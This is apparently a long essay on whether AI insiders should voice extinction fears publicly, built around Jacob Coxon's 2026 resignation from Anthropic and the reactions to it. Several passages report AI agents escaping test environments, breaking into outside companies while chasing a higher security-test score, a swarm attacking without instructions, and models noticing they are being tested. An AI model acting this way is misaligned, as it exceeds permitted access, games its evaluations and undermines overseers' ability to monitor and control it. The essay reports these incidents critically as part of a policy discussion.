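Hubinger's statement of support for Coxon is weaker evidence of sincerity because he kept his job. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour called the statement "officially sanctioned, even approved". If Seymour is right, Hubinger gave up little by making it.

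### Whether the warnings are marketing

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can also serve as an advertisement, whether or not anyone intends it to. AI companies have spent enormous sums and need people to believe they are building the most powerful technology in history. If AI can end civilisation, Serazio wrote, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

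Neither Seymour nor Serazio accuses Coxon of lying. Seymour says he doesn't doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith, and Serazio allows that the risks may be real. Their charge concerns the effect of Coxon's words, so the shares he lost don't answer it, though they would answer a charge of insincerity. A warning can raise a company's share price and still be true. But if the charge is right, listeners shouldn't treat a company's own warnings as a reluctant confession, as they might if a food manufacturer announced that its soup was poisonous.

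Seymour separately argues that the warning is false. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers talk as if it had goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, then treat those supposed goals as real causes that could produce others, such as self-preservation. People do sometimes make this mistake. But the danger depends on what a system does. A chess program defends its king without wanting anything, and the models that got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 did so whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

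In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that AI companies must stop building the technology and try to stop everybody else if they believe their own warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He compared a report Anthropic published in June 2026, about AI that builds its own successors, to an imaginary glossy report from Ford. It warned that the company's pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and added that nothing could be done while "less cautious" carmakers existed. Newport called the practice "doom trolling". The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) reproduces much of the New York Times op-ed in which he first made the argument. The op-ed suggests that the companies might want to impress investors before selling shares, or attract engineers who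 share these fears. It also cites the investor David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hamper smaller competitors.

Newport's dilemma leaves out a company that believes the danger is real but also believes that withdrawing would make things worse. That belief may be self-serving, but a company can hold it sincerely. His complaint is stronger against the promise in Anthropic's report. By his account, Anthropic said in the report that the industry should slow down if possible, but that it would have to keep going while the least cautious developers did. A promise to stop if everyone else does requires nothing of the company until everyone else agrees. Delaying a profitable model, or accepting rules that bind the company before they bind others, would be much better evidence that it is sincere.

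One of Newport's readers thought fossil-fuel companies were a better comparison than Ford. Those companies knew in the 1970s that their products endangered people and worked hard to hide it. If companies with dangerous products normally conceal the danger, AI companies' warnings need explaining. Another reader replied that AI companies might have found that publicising the danger serves the same purpose as hiding it.

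Technology executives' public statements don't fit well with the theory that warnings of extinction are marketing for AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg said "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, these executives would have had a reason to encourage it. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but by 2023, when he had a popular product to sell, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct.

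Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called claims that AI warnings are marketing "clearly false". He cited a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. He also found that Amodei was discussing the destruction of humanity by superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. OpenAI did not yet exist and Anthropic was founded eight years later, so he was not marketing either company.

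This is strong evidence that Amodei was sincere in 2013, and decent evidence that he still is. It doesn't show why his company publishes a particular report today, since people in a company have different motives. Alexander himself quotes the New Yorker's account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on ethics. Hedley presented a plan to avoid an AI arms race, and remembered that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. A warning can begin with someone who is frightened and then be handled by a colleague who sees that it helps with recruitment.

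Frightening people is also a risky way to sell to them. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) pointed out that it could lead voters to demand regulation.

### Sincere people who may be wrong

By September, Newport himself had moved away from marketing as an explanation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he blamed an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He thought Hubinger's fears really concerned a narrow class of programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. They become dangerous when companies give them hacking tools, remove most of the safety checks and let them run for days without supervision. He doubted that such programs could become superintelligent, but thought they could do a great deal of damage, and said the companies could stop developing them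 while losing almost no revenue.

If Newport is right, a more precise warning would have been more useful, because regulators can restrict unsupervised hacking programs far more easily than "AI". But he probably understates how hard it would be for the companies to give these programs up, since a company that wants AI to do its research also needs programs that can work for days without supervision.

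Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports openly released models, believed that Coxon was acting in good faith and that many frontier company employees held similar views. But he argued that living among colleagues who talk about AI with religious fervour distorts their judgement. He thought they had been right about AI's progress when few others were, but that this didn't mean they were right about what comes next. He expected AI to speed up research much less than they expected, because people still have to build the systems and decide how to use scarce computers, and because models that excel at mathematics or programming remain poor at other kinds of thinking. He considered the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing, but took seriously the chance of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and attacks with biological weapons.

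In terms of Farah's second calculation, Lambert is saying that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He argues that these companies attract people who expect AI to transform everything and who reinforce one another once there, so some would issue warnings whether or not the danger was real. This may well inflate their estimates, but Alexander's survey suggests that company culture can't be the whole explanation, since most of the researchers in it worked elsewhere. However, the survey's 2023 question about extinction set no deadline, so a researcher who answered 10 per cent wasn't necessarily agreeing with Coxon that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

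A reader argued to Lambert that losing control of AI didn't depend on the forecast he disputed, because OpenAI's models had already broken into the website of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any runaway self-improvement. An incident like this can sway a listener who discounts insiders' opinions, because she can examine it without trusting anyone's forecast.

Forlini wanted more such evidence from Coxon. She complained that he named no project that should be shut down, showed no emails and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that public fear without details would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that he hadn't revealed any non-public information.

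Coxon may have had no misconduct to reveal. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. He couldn't document something that hadn't happened yet, but he could have made his claim easier to check, for example by listing what he expected AI systems to do over the following year and what would persuade him that he was wrong. Forlini also saw an advantage in Coxon's vagueness, because colleagues who aren't ready to prove their claims might find it easier to follow his example.

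### What repeated false alarms do

Sceptics often say that each warning not followed by a disaster makes the next one less believable. The best data on this come from weather forecasting. In the United States, roughly three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, after allowing for other differences such as the strength of the storm.

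People evidently learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, and some die as a result. But the effect is gradual. A single mistake doesn't make a forecaster worthless, and many people still take shelter even when most warnings are false.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) studied the same problem in a laboratory. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. They saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, and faced a large penalty if they didn't salt and the roads froze. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates both led to poor decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

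This supports including a probability in a candid warning. Someone who gives a danger a 10 per cent chance should expect nothing to happen nine times out of ten, and a listener who heard the number has no reason to think less of her when nothing does. If she correctly gives a 10 per cent chance to each of five unrelated dangers, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them will happen. If none does, a critic who remembers the warnings but not the probabilities will count five false alarms.

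Warnings about AI can be harder to check than weather warnings. Forecasters issue thousands of frost warnings, and people know by morning whether each was right. An AI researcher may be warning about something that can happen only once, and nobody can check her warning until it does. The public will judge her partly by how earlier, smaller alarms about AI turned out.

### GPT-2 and the MMR scare

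OpenAI raised one of the best-known early alarms in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. The company released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It said it wasn't sure this was the right decision. Newspapers described an AI too dangerous to release. That August, two computer science students from Brown University published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released its own full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

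OpenAI took a temporary precaution with GPT-2 and explained its doubts, which is close to what a candid organisation ought to do. Journalists left out the doubts and made the warning stronger, and sceptics have cited GPT-2 ever since as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. Warnings can also be weakened, as when Thiokol's managers softened their engineers' objection to the Challenger launch before passing it on. A researcher who warns the public can't prevent such changes, but she can put her estimate of the risk in the first sentence, where it is harder to leave out.

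A warning can do far more damage than the one about GPT-2 did. In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and twelve colleagues published a paper in the *Lancet* about twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. For most of the children, a parent or doctor had linked the start of symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they hadn't proved a connection. At a press conference, however, Wakefield called for doctors to stop giving the combined vaccine and offer three separate ones.

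Over the next few years, the share of two-year-olds in England who had received MMR fell from a peak of about 92 per cent to about 80 per cent. England and Wales had 56 confirmed cases of measles in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008. In 2006 a boy died of an acute measles infection, the first such death in Britain in 14 years. Large studies, including a Danish one of more than 650,000 children published in 2019, found no link between MMR and autism.

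In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers who hoped to sue the vaccine's manufacturers had been paying Wakefield. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and Britain's General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register.

Wakefield, a hospital doctor defying the medical establishment, looked like someone who deserved a hearing. He also suffered terribly for his warning, but that is no evidence of his sincerity, because he hadn't expected to. When he spoke, he was receiving money that the public didn't know about. Listeners can treat a sacrifice as evidence of sincerity only if they know that the speaker expected it and what he stood to gain.

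The MMR scare did harm because the precaution people took, refusing the vaccine, left children vulnerable to measles. A false tornado warning only sends a family to the cellar for half an hour. The harm from a false warning about AI falls somewhere between the two, depending on how people respond. Another month of testing does little harm, but a long worldwide halt could delay new medicines, and a badly designed rule might stop a careful company but not a careless one. A researcher who asks for drastic measures therefore needs better evidence than one who asks for a test.

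### Understating a danger to stay credible

Many experts respond to the risk of a false alarm by understating what they believe. The climate scientist James Hansen called this scientific reticence in a 2007 paper about rising seas. A lawyer had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't name one on the spot, although he had talked and written to several who seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets. He suspected that scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about failing to warn of a real danger, because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner.

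In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues looked for bias in published climate forecasts and concluded that scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". For example, satellites measured the sea rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the UN's climate panel had projected less than 2. They traced the bias partly to scientists' regard for restraint and scepticism, which leads them to demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one, even when both are equally uncertain.

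Reticence isn't always a mistake, though. Hansen thought the sea might rise by up to five metres this century if the loss of ice doubled every decade. In 2021 the UN climate panel put the likely rise under very high emissions at about 0.6 to 1 metre, though it couldn't rule out a much larger one. Hansen's quieter colleagues may have been right to doubt his figure but wrong to keep their own worries private.

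Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would advance. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. This shows that undramatic forecasts about AI can be badly wrong, but not that forecasts of extinction are right, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and still be controllable.

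An expert who understates a risk protects her credibility only if the danger never arrives. If it does, people will ask why she played it down. Surveys of people in tornado-prone areas suggest that they trust forecasters less both when they think storms have arrived without warning and when they think warnings have been false. Giving a probability protects an expert against both complaints better than choosing the mildest phrase.

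### How people respond to blunt talk about AI

Soares believes that bluntness is more persuasive than most of his colleagues expect, because he thinks listeners copy a speaker's embarrassment or ease. He advises speakers whose warnings are dismissed to ask what the listener knows that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. That question might silence a sceptic, but it appeals to authority, and the sceptic could answer that other eminent researchers aren't worried.

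In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that it backfires when people who fear superintelligence talk to officials about unemployment, deepfakes or bioterrorism instead. He says listeners are good at spotting dishonesty and will notice that something is off. He adds that the blunt conversation usually goes better, that measures against deepfakes won't stop superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead people to the subject gradually.

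Soares's claim about spotting dishonesty is doubtful as it stands. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined some 200 studies in 2006 and found that people could tell lies from truth only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. But Soares is mostly talking about arguments, not faces or voices, and an official can find a bill like SB 1047 oddly mild without being good at catching liars.

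Soares's best evidence is the reaction to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book about extinction that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the essay that MIRI published, he says they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one cited a lack of time. He also reports that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, that most people working in AI declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public.

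These endorsements show that respectable people will lend their names to a blunt warning. They don't test his idea about embarrassment, since readers can't see whether a book's authors are embarrassed. People can also endorse a warning as useful without believing it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the American military's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI's current course would lead to extinction, but thought the proposals for reducing the risk deserved serious consideration.

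In March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after on how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both polls. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 didn't change them.

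| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers changed their views the most, as one would expect if the arguments were new only to them. Two of the ten self-described experts became less worried, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

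The survey shows that a candid talk, followed by serious questions, didn't put this audience off. That is some evidence against the fear that people stop listening at the word "extinction", though people who would have stopped listening probably didn't attend. The survey can't show that Soares's arguments were good or that bluntness made the talk effective. It had no comparison group that heard a milder talk or none, and people may shift their answers towards a speaker's view out of politeness, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was also one of the survey's two authors. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than most people, and nobody surveyed them again a month later.

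### Whether extinction crowds out other dangers

Some critics worry that people who believe candid warnings may become preoccupied with extinction and neglect the harm AI already does, for instance by making biased decisions. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants much more. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose an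 analysis to get the result they wanted.

That is good evidence about individual people, at least shortly after they read a few headlines. Institutions may behave differently, because a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money, while a reader can easily worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, raises this reservation about the experiments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a longer version of the charge, in which talk of extinction brings hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler reason why investment and talk of extinction rose together, that ChatGPT made people both more eager to invest in AI and more afraid of it.

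Even people who believe a warning may do nothing about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and didn't name AI, so only about 2 per cent thought it likely and named AI. By those rounded figures, voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a priority.

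Some of them may have ticked "likely" without much thought. Others may believe it but see nothing they could do, much like Forlini's friend, an arts reporter who asked her what she thought about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Coxon's advice was for other researchers, so Forlini found nothing in it to tell her friend.

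## What happened after AI insiders warned the public

In the early summer of 2026, few of the American voters who expected AI to end humanity treated it as a political priority. That September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached far more people than any earlier warning from an AI insider, and politicians, executives and other researchers reacted within days. Step C5 in the argument for candour is that enough people would believe a warning and act better because of it. Whether that is true depends on how much of the reaction Coxon caused and whether any of it made AI safer.

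### Five warnings from 2023 to 2026

Coxon was repeating what better-known people had already said. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post with earlier warnings and collected most of the view counts below. The last figure comes from *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the technology blogger paddo.

| Date | Who spoke | Main message | Views on X | Early response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, leaving Google | General AI may come much sooner than he had thought, and could be catastrophic | He spoke to a newspaper | Wide news coverage |
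| May 2024 | Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | OpenAI had put products ahead of safety | 6.1 million | Sam Altman agreed that there was more to do |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | "The world is in peril", from AI and much else | About 1 million in two days | Some mockery |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff of frontier companies | Governments should develop the tools to slow AI down | They published a website | OpenAI endorsed the idea |
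| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone this decade | 169 million in five days | Colleagues agreed, and senators from both parties voiced alarm |

Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, but he said the company had acted responsibly. ChatGPT was five months old, and he had no public backlash against AI to draw on. Two months earlier, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives hadn't stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. That October President Biden ordered companies to share safety test results for their largest models with the government. The warnings of 2023 may have contributed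 to the order, but President Trump revoked it about 15 months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Altman replied that Leike's criticism was right and that OpenAI was committed to doing better. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks.

Sharma's warning was much vaguer. He wrote that the danger came from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises", and explained this in a footnote about a "poly-crisis". Gizmodo traced the footnote to a book on CosmoErotic Humanism. PC Gamer quoted a commentator who thought the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre". Readers had got used to such letters, as President Johnson's officials got used to George Ball's objections.

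The staff letter came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that progress. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't mention extinction.

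Fortune named some of the senior signatories: Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI itself said that the world might one day need to pace AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He was trying to reduce pluralistic ignorance, and gathering more than a thousand signatures is a good way to do that.

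### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had spent all but the last four months of that time at OpenAI. On the evening of 8 September he published seven posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but admitted their fear in private. This last point is C2, the claim that softening misleads listeners, and Coxon had heard both the public and the private versions.

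He complained that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He thought the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", a workplace chat program. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he asked other researchers to rethink their work. He also suggested that preventing a race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

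The next day he told Axios that he had made his decision because models were getting harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He said that models noticing they were being tested was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also thought that people at Anthropic were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing ahead.

Coxon had prepared the announcement. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Most people with something important to announce would do the same if they could, but Coxon had help that Leike and Sharma may have lacked.

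Evan Hubinger made the story much bigger by replying that he agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People who study AI risk had been trading such numbers for years, and Amodei had publicly given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", but most of the public had never heard these estimates. People who heard only Hubinger's number could easily have missed his explanation, reported in The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future ones that could repeatedly improve themselves.

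Two more Anthropic researchers backed Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. That is hard to reconcile with what employees told Mills two months later, that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, though those employees may have meant different executives. At OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two safety researchers said in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. Anthropic's press office told CBS about the strength of the company's safeguards. The responses that week fit well with Neel Nanda's description of a large company as a collection of departments that barely agree.

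This agreement strengthened Coxon's report of what his colleagues believed, because journalists could no longer attribute the claim to one unhappy former employee. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thought the extinction scenario absurd but liked Coxon's posts for revealing how people at the two companies think. The agreement was much weaker evidence that the danger was real. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had worked in the same building and read the same research, so an outsider should count their agreement as more than one opinion but far fewer than four.

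### Amodei agrees and keeps building

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons, neither of which concerned Coxon. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was OpenAI's July incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked companies without instructions to do so and had sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

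He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

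The next day, according to paddo, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had left because he rejected the belief that Anthropic must build superintelligence itself since nobody else would do it responsibly. Amodei still held a version of that belief. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the situation a trap in which everybody seems to accept the danger but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

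In November Amodei was firmer, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He proposed five principles for a law, including testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He wrote that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it leads, but he conceded one of his critics' main points, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

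Amodei argues that slowing down makes sense in 2026, when it didn't in 2023, because researchers can now use the time. Early models couldn't deceive anybody competently, so researchers could learn little about deception from them, whereas current ones are a "gold mine". The argument is reasonable, but it also favours slowing down while Anthropic is ahead. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspected that the word "frontier" served to keep competitors out. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the industry police itself while its leading company prepared to sell shares to the public. A speed limit would constrain the leading company most, which counts in Amodei's favour, but if every company slowed down together, Anthropic would stay ahead.

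### Public opinion

Americans had turned against the AI industry before Coxon said anything, mostly over data centres. Lichtenberg cites three polling and research organisations that dated the change to February and March 2026, when opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. At least 71 per cent opposed having a data centre near them, which made data centres less popular than nuclear power plants. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

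Coxon therefore addressed people who already distrusted the companies he was accusing, though mainly because of their electricity bills. These polls can't show whether he made anyone more worried about extinction. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask the public the same question shortly before 8 September and again some weeks later. The poll of American voters in May and June 2026 gives a starting point, but the summer's escapes also happened after it, so they might be responsible for any increase in worry by the winter.

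A view on X means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen, so the view counts don't show how many people read the warnings. By paddo's figures, people reposted Coxon's first post about once for every 1,000 views, while Lichtenberg's figures for Sharma give about once for every 200. X presumably showed Coxon's post to many more people with no special interest in AI. A public warning is meant to reach such people, but most of them scrolled past this one.

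### Congress and the White House

Politicians responded within two days, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* collected their statements. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a way to switch dangerous AI off. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a briefing the following week. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

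Most of these people already held the views they expressed. Lieu was reviving an old proposal, and Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, however, had been among the loudest advocates of beating China to advanced AI, and he now called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that his voters had changed theirs.

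Later that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show listed warning signs of it, and pause advanced development. The magazine Reason described it that November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. Other members of Congress wanted to regulate the companies without banning superintelligence, their main goal. Transformer compared the leading proposals in December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without instruction, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take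 18 months to take effect, and it had one Republican backer.

None of these had become law by 4 December. Coxon's effect on legislation so far consists of statements and drafts, and some of the ideas in the drafts are older than his posts. This doesn't show that the warning failed, because three months is very little time for Congress to pass a law.

President Trump acted faster and asked for less. On 29 September he and six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary one-page accord that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to consider it sufficient, writing that the companies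 were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu treats the accord as Washington's answer to a run of safety failures at the companies, so the model escapes are at least as likely to have prompted it as Coxon's warning is.

### The companies and their staff

Several of the changes that people might credit to Coxon were already under way in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a security test. Altman said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had made OpenAI pause its model training. He then told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Amodei had been asking for faster political action since at least June. His *Policy on the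 AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree.

The clearest change after 8 September is that outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic promised this in Amodei's essay. Four days seems too short to write a long essay and settle such a commitment, so Amodei had probably begun both before Coxon resigned. If Anthropic and METR were already negotiating in August, Coxon could at most have sped up the talks.

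On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A company selling shares has legal reasons to list every serious risk, so this warning is weaker evidence of alarm than Hubinger's warning.

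The same afternoon, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, quiet objection had already failed at OpenAI. The timing also suggests that Coxon spoke rather late. A public warning about those specific weaknesses in the spring might have been more useful than a general one in September, although the public would have been calmer and less interested.

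Coxon also wanted to influence other researchers, and the evidence that candour worked is strongest here. Within days of his post, Hubinger, Marks, Benton and the two OpenAI researchers chose to respond to it publicly. According to paddo, Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, though the term doesn't quite fit Hubinger, who had already spoken candidly a year earlier. The day after Coxon's post, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improved. The company is unlikely to have arranged his appointment overnight, but Coxon's post and the responses to it may have made it easier for Christiano to say this.

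### Why Coxon's warning spread and earlier ones didn't

Nathan Lambert argued on Interconnects that Coxon had stumbled into a "powder keg", and that news of an unremarkable resignation spread because circumstances had changed so much. Lichtenberg also attributed the response to timing, citing a data-centre backlash that had made the public receptive, models that had escaped from their test environments, and visibly faster progress in AI. In paddo's view, the agreement of Coxon's colleagues mattered more, because it turned one man's claim into a disclosure by the people he was describing.

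Hubinger's reply surely helped the post spread. But he may have replied because it was already spreading, in which case his reply explains less of the spread than it seems to. Knowing how many views the post had when he replied could largely settle this.

The warnings differed in candour as well as in timing, but the explanations based on timing assume that Coxon said the same thing as everyone before him. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities, and a reader could have taken him to mean that the company was cutting corners on an ordinary product. Sharma never said clearly what he was afraid of. Coxon wrote that his colleagues thought AI could kill everyone within a few years, and Hubinger gave a numerical estimate of that risk.

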